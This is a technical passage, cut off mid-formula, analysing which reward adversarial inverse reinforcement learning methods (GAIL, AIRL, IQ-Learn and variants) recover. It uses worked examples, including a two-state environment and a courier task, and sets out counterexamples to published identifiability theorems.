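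If the policy class is a neural network that grows with N, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2β/(n+2β)), where n is the number of state variables and β is the smoothness of the expert's Q-function. For β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data with two state variables and 64 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it is given the shaping function to use.

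These results assume that the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run frequencies are available for the projection. When they are not, a second algorithm estimates the projection from another trajectory. This adds terms to the error bound, including one with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9. Bounds like this are often pessimistic, so the method may not need that much more data in practice.

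All these bounds are on the distance to the canonical reward, not to the expert's true reward. In the two-state example, these two rewards differ by 0.34 (root mean square) even after we add the constant that brings them closest, and more data can't reduce this difference.

The method also allows a different definition of "small". In an appendix, Belomestny and colleagues suggest choosing the compatible reward closest to some weighted sum of given features. With the single feature "in R" this selects d = 1, and with "arrives in R" it selects d = 0, as feature matching did. The modeller therefore still decides what the reward should be close to.

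### The training environment affects the answer

The projection uses the transition probabilities in two places, the term E[f(s')] and the expert's long-run frequencies. The same expert with the same goal can therefore have a different canonical reward in a different environment.

Suppose every action in the two-state example fails 10 per cent of the time, so that an agent heading for one state ends up in the other. The true reward is still 1 in R and 0 in L, and the difference in value between the states is still 1. But heading for R now raises the chance of arriving there by only 80 percentage points, so the expert's log odds of choosing it fall from 0.9 to 0.72. The compatible rewards become

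r = b + d·[in R] + 0.72·(1 − d)·[heads for R],

and the least-squares choice is d ≈ 0.33. The canonical reward now pays 0.33 for being in R and 0.48 for heading there, compared with 0.45 and 0.50 when actions always succeed. Someone comparing the two rewards might conclude that the expert's tastes had changed, although only the environment had.

### What is left in GAIL's discriminator

GAIL's regulariser isn't quadratic. Without an entropy term (λ = 0), the best policy is the expert's, so the discriminator D ends at ½ and the cost log D is −log 2 for every state-action pair. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. They are right for λ = 0, but with a small positive λ the discriminator retains some information, and we can work out which cost it contains.

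Ho and Ermon don't derive this limit, but it follows from their objective under idealised assumptions: there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures are known exactly, the discriminator can represent any function, training reaches the saddle point, and the expert tries every action in every state.

The regulariser is the expert's expected total of g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c). Its first two derivatives are

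g'(c) = −1 + e^c/(1 − e^c)

g''(c) = e^c/(1 − e^c)².

At c = −log 2, e^c = ½, so the first derivative of g is 0 and the second is 2. Near this point, g(c) is therefore approximately 2·log 2 + (c + log 2)².

Now write the cost as c = −log 2 + λk, where k(s,a) is the unknown part. Apart from a constant, the penalty is approximately λ²·Σ ρ_E·k². The rest of the objective is

min over π of (−λH(π) + E_π[c]) − E_E[c].

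The constant −log 2 cancels, because every policy makes the same total number of discounted visits. What remains is λ·ℓ(k), where ℓ(k) is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions if the expert is soft-optimal for the cost k with an entropy weight of 1. After dividing by λ, the objective is approximately

ℓ(k) − λ·Σ ρ_E(s,a)·k(s,a)².

So GAIL with a small entropy weight is approximately maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a weak quadratic penalty. By the argument for vanishing penalties, as λ goes to 0, k tends to the compatible cost with the smallest sum of squares, where each square is weighted in proportion to the expert's visits.

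The single-choice example is consistent with this. The difference between the two costs, divided by λ, is 0.29 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 0.1 and 0.88 for λ = 0.01. As λ shrinks, it approaches 0.9, the value that explains the expert's behaviour.

The quadratic approximation requires the assumption about the expert. If the expert never takes an action that the learner sometimes takes, the discriminator can identify the learner from that action with certainty, and the action's cost goes to 0 instead of staying near −log 2.

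In the two-state example, if the expert starts in R with probability 0.711, its discounted visits are proportional to the long-run frequencies, and GAIL's limit is the canonical least-squares reward, with d ≈ 0.448. If the expert always starts in L, only 64 per cent of its discounted visits are to R, and d is about 0.42. The selected reward therefore depends slightly on where the demonstrations start, although the expert's goal doesn't.

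This information is hard to extract in practice. With λ = 0.01 and d ≈ 0.448, the discriminator outputs about 0.503 for staying in L, 0.501 for moving out of L, 0.499 for staying in R and 0.501 for moving out of R. A neural network trained on samples could easily make errors larger than the differences between these values. A larger λ makes the differences easier to detect but pulls the policy further from the expert's.

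Other smooth f-divergences lead to the same limit. The penalty f*(c) − c has a second derivative of 1/f''(1) at its minimum, so changing f affects the strength of the quadratic penalty but not which compatible cost is smallest.

A method with an explicitly quadratic penalty behaves in the same way. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a Q-function directly and penalises the squared reward on the expert's state-action pairs. For a given learner, the best reward is proportional to (ρ_E − ρ_π)/ρ_E, which can become extremely large and negative where the expert rarely goes. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse a variant that averages the penalty equally over the expert's pairs and the learner's. The best reward is then

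r = (1/κ)·(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

where κ is the weight of the penalty. This reward always lies between −1/κ and 1/κ, which makes training more stable. But it is also zero everywhere once the learner matches the expert.

### Rewards that are always positive

If the agent acts forever, GAIL's restriction to positive rewards excludes no behaviour, because we can add a constant to make any bounded reward positive without changing which behaviour is optimal. But if an episode can end and the agent receives no reward afterwards, the constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward of log 2 per step adds up to 6.6 over ten steps and to 69.3 over a thousand.

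*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. The experiment fixed the discriminator's output at ½ for every state-action pair, so the reward contained no information from the demonstrations. The trained agent still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and higher than behavioural cloning's. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

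The same bias does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task with a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. A learner goes to the halfway point, returns to the start, and then follows the expert's route, which takes four steps. The step from the start to the halfway point makes up half of both trajectories, so D = ½ and the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's trajectory and a quarter of the learner's, so D = ⅓ and the reward is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

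expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

learner: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

The detour gives a higher return because the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. They mark this state with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise it. An expert that finishes early spends more time in this state than a learner that finishes later, so the discriminator gives the state a higher reward.

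The remedy works because it makes the expert's and the learner's total discounted visits equal again. Subtracting log 2 from every reward then doesn't change which policy earns more. The new reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the expert goes less often, so (ρ_E − ρ_π)·(r − log 2) is never negative. The expert's return is therefore at least as high as the learner's. In the three-state task, the expert earns 70.0 and the learner 69.0 if we compute the discriminator from discounted visits that include the absorbing state.

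Kostrikov and colleagues also tested this on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With GAIL's positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while their algorithm learned quickly. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the absorbing state, because their algorithm as printed also uses a different reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is high for the expert. This reward can be positive or negative.

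A reward that can take either sign may not be enough by itself. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that such rewards avoid the incentives both to prolong an episode and to cut it short. This is plausible late in training, when the learner resembles the expert and the reward is close to zero. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner is taught to end the episode quickly. They therefore recommend learning a reward for the absorbing state in this case too.

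Methods with a quadratic penalty also need care with absorbing states. Al-Hafez and colleagues criticise how IQ-Learn treats these states and report that their method's advantage is greatest in environments that have them. *RAPID* (2025) applies that method to fast drone flight, where episodes often end at a goal or in a collision, and still treats these end states separately to keep training stable.

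## Which reward does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover?

GAIL's discriminator stops being informative once the learner behaves like the expert, because its output depends only on how the two differ. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a small change that avoids this. We can compute the probability that the learner's policy gives to any action, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn it. For a single state-action pair, their idea gives

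D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the only part that training adjusts. D is now the probability that the pair came from the expert, the opposite of Ho and Ermon's labelling.

Suppose the task is a single choice between two actions. The expert picks the better one 71.1 per cent of the time, and the learner picks each half the time. For the better action, the correct D is 0.711/(0.711 + 0.5) ≈ 0.59. GAIL's network has to produce this number directly, and the number falls to 0.5 as the learner comes to match the expert. In the new form, e^f = 0.711 gives the correct D for this learner and every other. So f depends only on the expert, and we can read it as a reward.

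### From trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues used a discriminator over whole trajectories. It has exp(−c(τ))/Z in place of e^f, and the learner's probability of the whole trajectory in place of π(a|s). Here c(τ) is the total cost of trajectory τ and Z is a learned normalising constant. They proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, the sampling-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning used in the almond-pouring experiment. The cost receives the same gradient as in guided cost learning, and the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy. They add that in GAIL, by contrast, the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered.

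Their paper was purely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it performed badly, which they attribute to the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories. With 50 demonstrations on the running task Half-Cheetah, it scored −671, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. They therefore applied the same idea to single steps. The resulting algorithm, AIRL, scored 1,840 on the same task. Like GAIL, AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and updating the policy. It trains the discriminator by adjusting f, and updates the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

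"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also trains the discriminator on the learner's transitions from the previous 20 rounds. Without these transitions, f can lose what it learned about earlier policies and explain behaviour only near the current policy.

### The entropy term returns

The policy's reward simplifies, because D and 1 − D have the same denominator:

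log D − log(1 − D) = log e^f − log π = f − log π.

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so a policy that maximises the total of f − log π is soft-optimal for the reward f with λ = 1. This entropy term follows from the form of AIRL's discriminator, whereas in GAIL it was separate and optional.

With several states, f is not quite independent of the learner during training. For a given learner, the best f is

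f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(μ_E(s)/μ_π(s)),

where π_E is the expert's policy and μ_E(s) and μ_π(s) are the discounted visits of the expert and the learner to state s. The second term raises the reward in states that the learner visits too rarely.

In the two-state example, suppose the learner starts by choosing its actions with a coin toss, and in every round we train f and then the policy as far as possible. The initial policy visits R less often than the expert does, so the first f makes R too attractive, and the next policy goes there 83 per cent of the time. The next three policies go to R 61, 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and the sequence converges to the expert's 71 per cent. At that point the learner's visits match the expert's, so the second term is zero and f = log π_E.

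Fu and colleagues justify the method by showing that the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. The gradients are equal only when the policy is already soft-optimal for the current f, and the derivation leaves out discounting. Gleave and Toyer note that with discounting the two objectives no longer coincide exactly. This affects the path of training, but not the argument that f = log π_E once the learner matches the expert.

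Many reinforcement learning algorithms add their own entropy bonus, which changes the reward that AIRL recovers. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that training AIRL's policy with soft actor-critic, which has such a bonus, leaves a term in the recovered reward that depends on the policy, and therefore on the training environment. They recommend using an algorithm without the bonus to recover the reward. Their proof assumes that training without the bonus involves no entropy, although f − log π already contains some. Even so, the bonus also changes the recovered reward when the expert is soft-optimal. In the two-state example with a state-only reward, an extra entropy weight of 0.1 lowers the learner's probability of going to R from 71 to 70 per cent and raises the recovered reward gap from 1 to 1.04. An extra weight of 1 lowers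 the probability to 64 per cent and raises the gap to 1.27.

### What an unrestricted f contains

Suppose f can be any function of state and action, and training succeeds. The learner then matches the expert, so the best D is ½ for every pair. Setting e^f/(e^f + π_E) = ½ gives e^f = π_E, and therefore

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

This is the log-policy reward, which has d = 0 in the two-state example.

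Many rewards explain the expert equally well, but using a discriminator on single steps instead of whole trajectories rules out all but one. If all trajectories have the same length and the same first and last states, shaping adds the same amount to each. The constant Z absorbs this change, so the trajectory discriminator gives the same output for every shaped version of a reward. The one-step discriminator compares e^f with π(a|s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1 in every state, the values of e^f must do so too at the optimum. This sets one condition per state, and the compatible rewards have exactly one free number per state, so the reward is fully determined.

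Fu and colleagues moved from whole trajectories to single steps to reduce noise, but the move also acts as a prior. It gives zero probability to every reward whose exponentials don't sum to 1 over the actions in each state. Ho and Ermon's theory doesn't cover this case, because the set of rewards this prior allows is not convex. If we average two different rewards from the set, the exponentials of the average sum to less than 1 in some state.

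The reward f − log π that trains the policy is zero everywhere by the end of training, so AIRL's discriminator output is as uninformative as GAIL's. We can recover f only because log π enters the formula separately. An unrestricted f then equals log π, so it contains no information beyond the learned policy, and taking the logarithm of a policy trained with GAIL would give the same reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward "heavily entangled" because its value for each action depends on what the best policy in the training environment would do.

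### Splitting f into reward and shaping

To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues write f as the sum of two learned functions:

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. Ideally, h will absorb the shaping and leave the expert's reward in g.

If g may depend on the action, nothing makes this happen. Take any h, and in a deterministic environment define

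g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s),

where s' is the state that a leads to. Then f is log π_E again, and the discriminator's output is the same as before. In the two-state example, g is then the compatible reward with d = h(R) − h(L). The split has reproduced the whole family of compatible rewards, and the discriminator's training objective doesn't distinguish between its members.

Other details of training then determine which reward is recovered. econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation of a software package for estimating rewards from choices, describes an implementation that adds a small penalty on the squares of g and h to stop them drifting in directions that leave behaviour unchanged. If g could depend on the action, a very weak penalty of this kind would select d ≈ 0.35 in the two-state example, as would plain gradient descent from g = h = 0 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty on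 the reward alone gave 0.448, so the recovered reward depends on whether we also penalise h.

### Why a state-only g makes the difference

Fu and colleagues therefore allow g to depend only on the state. In the two-state example, we can find the result from the family of compatible rewards. A state-only reward must be the same for both actions in L, which requires

0 = 0.9 − 0.9d,

and for both actions in R, which requires

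0.9 + 0.1d = d.

Both equations give d = 1, the true value. They agree because the true reward depends only on the state. If the expert's reward also depended on the action, the equations could contradict each other, and then no state-only reward would fit.

AIRL reaches the same answer through g and h. At the optimum, f must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability for each transition:

g(L) + 0.9h(L) − h(L) = log 0.289

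g(L) + 0.9h(R) − h(L) = log 0.711

g(R) + 0.9h(R) − h(R) = log 0.711

g(R) + 0.9h(L) − h(R) = log 0.289.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.9·(h(R) − h(L)) = 0.9, so h is higher by 1 in R. Subtracting the first from the third gives g(R) − g(L) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If we set g(L) = 0, the first equation gives h(L) ≈ 12.41, which is exactly the soft value V(L) under the true reward. The solution is:

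| Transition | f = log π_E | Reward g(s) | Shaping 0.9h(s') − h(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | −1.24 | 0 | −1.24 |
| L to R | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 |
| R to R | −0.34 | 1 | −1.34 |
| R to L | −1.24 | 1 | −2.24 |

The values of f are those of the unrestricted version. The restriction changes only how AIRL divides them between g and h.

The general argument assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the true reward r depends only on the state. The soft Bellman equations then give log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to f and collecting the terms for each state gives

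[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side doesn't depend on s', so h − V must have the same value in all the states that can follow s. If enough states share successors, as L and R do, this value is the same number k everywhere. Substituting h = V + k gives

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k.

So g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the true value function plus a constant.

In practice, the reward tends to be less accurate than the policy. The econirl documentation reports a simulated test with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the true reward depended only on the state. With 24,000 observations, the total variation distance between the learned and true policies was 0.006, on a scale from 0 (identical action probabilities) to 1, while the normalised error of the reward was about 0.10.

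### The restriction as a regulariser

In Ho and Ermon's terms, requiring g(s) means using a regulariser that is zero for costs that depend only on the state and infinite for all others. Its conjugate is zero if the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, and infinite otherwise, because with any difference in visits, some state-only cost can make the learner's excess cost arbitrarily large. Inverse reinforcement learning with this regulariser is therefore feature matching with one feature per state. In the two-state example, this is the same as matching the single feature "is in R", which also gave d = 1.

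AIRL applies the restriction to g and not to f, but this doesn't add to the policies that can be soft-optimal. Shaping doesn't affect which policy is soft-optimal, so any policy that is soft-optimal for some f of this form is also soft-optimal for some state-only reward. The function h lets the discriminator represent the logarithm of the expert's policy without requiring the reward to include the value function.

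Restricting the reward to a function of the state can exclude the true reward, because this prior gives some rewards zero probability. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward, about half of its score with an unrestricted one. The standard reward for this task penalises large motor commands, which a function of the state can't do, so the restriction probably caused at least part of the drop. Fu and colleagues accept the lower score because they want a reward they can reuse in other environments, and they use the unrestricted form when they only want to imitate.

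Their continuous-control experiments restrict the reward further by making g linear in the state variables, while h is a two-layer neural network. Linearity makes it harder for g to absorb shaping, but it also rules out every nonlinear state-only reward. Success in these experiments therefore reflects both the state-only restriction and the linear one.

### Random transitions

If actions have random results, the logarithm of the expert's policy is

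log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

The soft advantage, log π_E, depends on the average value of the next state, whereas f contains h(s') for the state the agent actually reached. With g = r and h = V, f is therefore higher than log π_E when that state's value is above the average and lower when it is below. These errors average to zero over many transitions from the same state and action, so Fu and colleagues call f a "single-sample estimate" of the soft advantage.

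But the discriminator's loss is not linear in f, so errors that average to zero still affect training. Suppose that, in the two-state example with actions that fail 10 per cent of the time, the learner already matches the expert and AIRL has found g = r and h = V. The correct D is ½ for every transition, because nothing distinguishes the learner from the expert. But when an agent heads for L and accidentally ends up in R, f exceeds log π_E by 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, so D is 0.69. When it heads for R and accidentally ends up in L, D is 0.31. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) points out that in such cases D = ½ may be unattainable for any g and h of this form.

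Training reduces these errors by making h flatter, just as random errors in an explanatory variable flatten a fitted regression line. A flatter h also makes the recovered reward smaller. If the expert starts in L and data is unlimited, the policy and the discriminator settle when the reward gap between R and L is about 0.74 instead of 1. The learner then heads for R 63 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the expert. This happens even though the true and recovered rewards are both state-only. The error here affects only the reward's scale, so an agent that maximises return alone would still go to R. With more states and actions of varying reliability, some differences in reward could shrink more than others.

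If we know the transition probabilities, we can avoid the problem by replacing h(s') in f with its average over next states. In the example, the condition on h becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × (h(R) − h(L)) = 0.72, so h(R) − h(L) = 1 and the reward gap is 1 again. When the probabilities are unknown, the algorithm has to estimate them. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proposes learning a model of the transitions and using its predictions in the shaping term, and derives a bound on how much model errors can reduce the agent's performance.

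## When does a state-only restriction identify the reward?

In the two-state example, the true reward is the only compatible reward that depends on the state alone. Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues gives a condition on the environment under which a state-only reward that explains the expert must equal the true reward plus a constant. Their Theorem 5.2 claims that a reward must be state-only to give the right policy under all dynamics. Theorem 5.1 fails in some environments with random transitions, and Theorem 5.2 holds only in a narrower form.

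### Decomposability

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment satisfies their decomposability condition if every state is linked to every other. The two-state example satisfies it, because an agent in L can go to L or R.

A state-only restriction does not identify the reward for a courier who drives from a depot to either A or B and can only return to the depot from there. A and B are linked because the depot leads to both, but no state leads to both A and the depot. Suppose the true reward is 0 at the depot, 1 at A and −1 at B. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at the depot, −0.8 at A and −2.8 at B explains the same behaviour, because every round trip includes one stop at the depot, where the reward is 2 higher, and one at A or B, where it is 1.8 lower. If the courier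 later gets the option of waiting at the depot, an agent that maximises the second reward will wait there forever, while one that maximises the true reward will still drive to A.

Cao and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in any environment that cycles through groups of states in a fixed order. Fu and colleagues point out that the ambiguity does not arise if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is, because the environment is then decomposable.

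### The proof of Theorem 5.1

Let r be the true reward and r' a state-only reward with the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment. Two soft-optimal policies are equal only if their Q-functions differ by a function of the state, so Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Putting both into the soft Bellman equation gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s')|s,a] is the average potential of the next state after action a. No other term depends on the action, so this average must be the same for every action in s. Fu and colleagues conclude that all successors of s have the same potential. Under decomposability, the links spread this equality to all states. Φ is then a constant k, and r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k.

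Equal averages imply equal potentials when transitions are deterministic, because each action then has a single successor, but they need not when transitions are random.

Suppose an agent can pass, which leads to the state Rest, or toss a coin, which leads to Heads or Tails with equal probability. It has the same two options in every state, and its reward is 1 in Heads and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 1, tossing is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 more than passing, so the agent tosses 61 per cent of the time. An agent with a reward of 1 in Tails and 0 elsewhere would behave identically. The two rewards differ by a potential of 1 in Heads, −1 in Tails and 0 in Rest, whose expected value is 0 after either action.

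All three states are linked, so Theorem 5.1 would rule this out. If the agent could later place the coin by hand, the wrong reward would make it choose the wrong side.

### Actions that change nothing

In an extreme case, the demonstrations contain no information about a state-only reward. Suppose every action in the two-state example fails half the time. Staying and moving then each lead to L or R with equal probability. Under any state-only reward, the two actions have the same Q-value, so the soft-optimal policy chooses each with probability ½. L and R are still linked, because L can lead to both.

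AIRL would still return a definite answer here. Its learner matches the expert from the start, so the best discriminator gives ½ for every transition, which requires

g(s) + 0.9h(s') − h(s) = log ½

for every s and s'. This holds only if g and h are both constant. AIRL would therefore report that the expert doesn't care where it is, even though the true reward is 1 in R and 0 in L. If someone then repaired the controls, an agent with AIRL's reward would keep choosing at random.

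Fu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in a separate theorem about what AIRL itself recovers, but not in Theorem 5.1. The econirl documentation includes this assumption when it states AIRL's guarantee.

### The condition that suffices

Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state. P_aΦ then lists the expected potential of the next state from each state. The proof of Theorem 5.1 works for random transitions if constants are the only functions Φ that satisfy

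(P_a − P_b)Φ = 0 for all actions a and b.

This condition is also necessary. If a non-constant Φ satisfies the equations, r + γP_aΦ − Φ is the same for every action, so it is another state-only reward with the same policy. It can't equal r plus a constant c, because when γ is below 1, only a constant Φ solves γP_aΦ − Φ = c.

In the two-state example, the equations reduce to Φ(L) = Φ(R). If actions fail 10 per cent of the time, they become 0.8·(Φ(L) − Φ(R)) = 0, which has the same solutions. If actions fail half the time, they become 0 = 0 and allow any Φ. In the coin environment, all three states give the same equation,

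Φ(Rest) = ½Φ(Heads) + ½Φ(Tails),

which leaves one free number besides the constant.

This condition is equivalent to decomposability when transitions are deterministic. If they are random, decomposability is still necessary but not sufficient. Decomposability fails when the states form two or more groups with no links between them. All successors of any given state then belong to one group, so a potential that is 1 in one group and 0 elsewhere has the same average after every action from that state, and the condition fails too.

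We can reach the same condition from the formula for compatible rewards, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]. A state-only reward must be the same for any two actions a and b, so

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ·[(P_a − P_b)V](s).

The demonstrations reveal the left side and the transition matrices, which leaves a system of linear equations for V. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering action-independent rewards, a result they present as a generalisation of Fu and colleagues' theorem. These conditions also depend on which functions the differences between transition matrices map to zero.

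There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations and only |S| − 1 unknown differences in V, so the condition often holds. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition matrices, which gives 48 equations for 15 unknowns. If the matrices had few zeros, the condition almost certainly held. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant with a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped one with an action-dependent reward. However, Fu and colleagues show the recovered rewards only as coloured grids, in which a moderate error in scale would be hard to see.

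Even when the condition holds, the equations can be nearly uninformative. Cao and colleagues warn that reward estimates are unstable if the linear system is badly conditioned, so that small errors in the policy can cause large errors in the solution. If actions in the two-state example fail 45 per cent of the time, the expert heads for R only 52 per cent of the time. The reward gap estimated from 1,000 observed choices then has a standard error of about 0.70, compared with 0.08 when actions always succeed.

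### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

By Theorem 5.2, a reward that gives the same optimal policy as the true state-only reward under all dynamics must itself be state-only. Fu and colleagues argue for this with an environment like the courier's, where the true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for taking the road to A and −1 for taking the road to B gives the same optimal policy there. But if the two roads swap destinations, an agent with the road-based reward still takes the road that used to lead to A, and now visits B on every trip.

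This example shows that one action-dependent reward fails, but the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is false for those. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s', but it gives the same optimal policy as r under all dynamics, by Ng, Harada and Russell's result.

The theorem holds for rewards r'(s,a) that don't depend on the next state. A short proof uses an environment in which actions change nothing. The soft-optimal policy for the true reward is then uniform. The soft-optimal policy for r' is proportional to exp(r'(s,a)/λ), which is uniform only if r'(s,a) is the same for every action.

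### The rank of P − I

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that decomposability is overly restrictive and hard to verify. They replace it with a condition on a single matrix P, which contains the probability of going from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. The condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

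where I is the identity matrix. They describe it as both necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant.

Their proof starts from the same equation as Fu and colleagues' but averages it over the expert's actions. With b = r' − r, this gives

(γP − I)Φ = b.

They observe that, as γ approaches 1, the rank condition leaves only constant solutions to (P − I)Φ = 0, and they conclude that Φ is constant. But the right side of their equation is b, the unknown difference between the two rewards, not 0. The rank condition implies that b determines Φ up to a constant, but it doesn't restrict b. Setting b to 0 assumes that the rewards are equal, which is what the proof should establish.

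The two-state environment with useless actions is a counterexample. Every entry of P is ½, so P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires. If Φ(L) = 0, Φ(R) = 1 and γ = 0.9, then b is 0.45 in L and −0.55 in R. Every equation in the proof holds, but the true rewards of 0 in L and 1 in R become a recovered reward of 0.45 in both states. The coin environment is another counterexample, since P − I has rank 2 there and the demonstrations still can't distinguish a preference for Heads from a preference for Tails.

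The condition isn't necessary either. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a three-state environment as one that satisfies decomposability but from which AIRL can't recover the reward. The agent can never leave the first or third state, and from the second it goes to each of the three states with probability one third, so P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

But this P could describe two different environments. In one, the second state offers three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert chooses them equally often. The transitions are then deterministic and all the states are linked, so the demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant. In the other, every action in the second state leads to a random state, and the demonstrations provide no information about a state-only reward. Averaging over actions removes the differences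 between these environments, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

The rank of P − I equals |S| − 1 exactly when the expert's Markov chain has a single recurrent class, meaning only one set of states in which the expert can end up permanently. The rank therefore depends on where the expert goes in the long run and doesn't measure how much its choices affect where it goes.

### Large random environments

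In practice, P is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, drawing each row uniformly from all probability distributions over the next state. They prove that with high probability one singular value of P − I is 0 and the others are within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1. If another singular value were close to 0, the rank condition would nearly fail. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the result.

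The rank can be derived without random matrix theory. A row drawn this way almost surely gives every state a positive probability, so the agent can reach any state from any other and the rank must be |S| − 1.

In the same random model, the condition on P_a − P_b also holds almost surely if the two actions have independently drawn transition matrices. But the largest singular value of P_a − P_b is about 2√2/√|S|, which is 0.09 for 900 states and 0.06 for 2,500. In a large environment of this kind, every action spreads the agent almost evenly over all the states, so even large differences in value between states hardly affect its choices. The reward therefore becomes harder to estimate as the number of states grows.

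Most real environments are different. In a maze, for example, an agent can reach only a few neighbouring positions in one step, so almost every entry of P is zero. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to environments with known obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect a small share of the rows of P.

They conclude that when AIRL's rewards transfer poorly, the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, not AIRL itself. That may be true of particular experiments, but the rank argument does not support it.

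### Adding a transition model

Random transitions distort the reward that AIRL recovers, and *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* addresses this with a learned transition model T̂ in the shaping term:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE_T̂[h(s')] − h(s).

The method updates the model throughout training and also uses it to generate artificial experience for the policy.

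The paper tests this on five simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise added to the environment. With ten expert trajectories, the mean best scores on the three hardest tasks were:

| Task | Expert | AIRL | GAIL | With transition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,786 | 2,092 | 1,267 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,567 | 464 | 369 | 889 |
| Walker2d | 3,109 | 1,171 | 1,263 | 2,509 |

For these results, AIRL and GAIL trained for ten million steps and the new method for one million. Without the added noise, the new method's advantage was less consistent. On HalfCheetah, it scored 6,510 with 1,000 trajectories, about twice AIRL's 3,238 but well below Discriminator-Actor-Critic's 10,102. The paper suggests that errors in the transition model caused the shortfall. On the video game BattleZone, which is random by design, the new method scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for a version of AIRL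 adapted to images and 22,300 for the expert.

These are strong results for imitation, but they don't isolate the effect of the new shaping term, because the method also reuses old data and trains on model-generated experience. The paper reports that both the shaping term and the model-based training contribute, and that the model-based training is crucial for learning from less data. The scores measure the policy in the environment where it trained, so they can't confirm the paper's suggestion that the method recovers a more accurate reward.

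The method lets R depend on the action, so it gives up the state-only restriction that could identify the reward. For any h, some R explains the expert equally well. Even if R were state-only and the transition model were perfect, identification would still require the condition on P_a − P_b. In the environment with useless actions, averaging over next states would leave h unconstrained, so the algorithm could return any state-only reward.

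The paper's bound on the reward error has a similar limitation. It guarantees that for every reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, another explains the expert under the learned model and differs from the first by at most

γ/(1 − γ)·|S|·ε·R_max,

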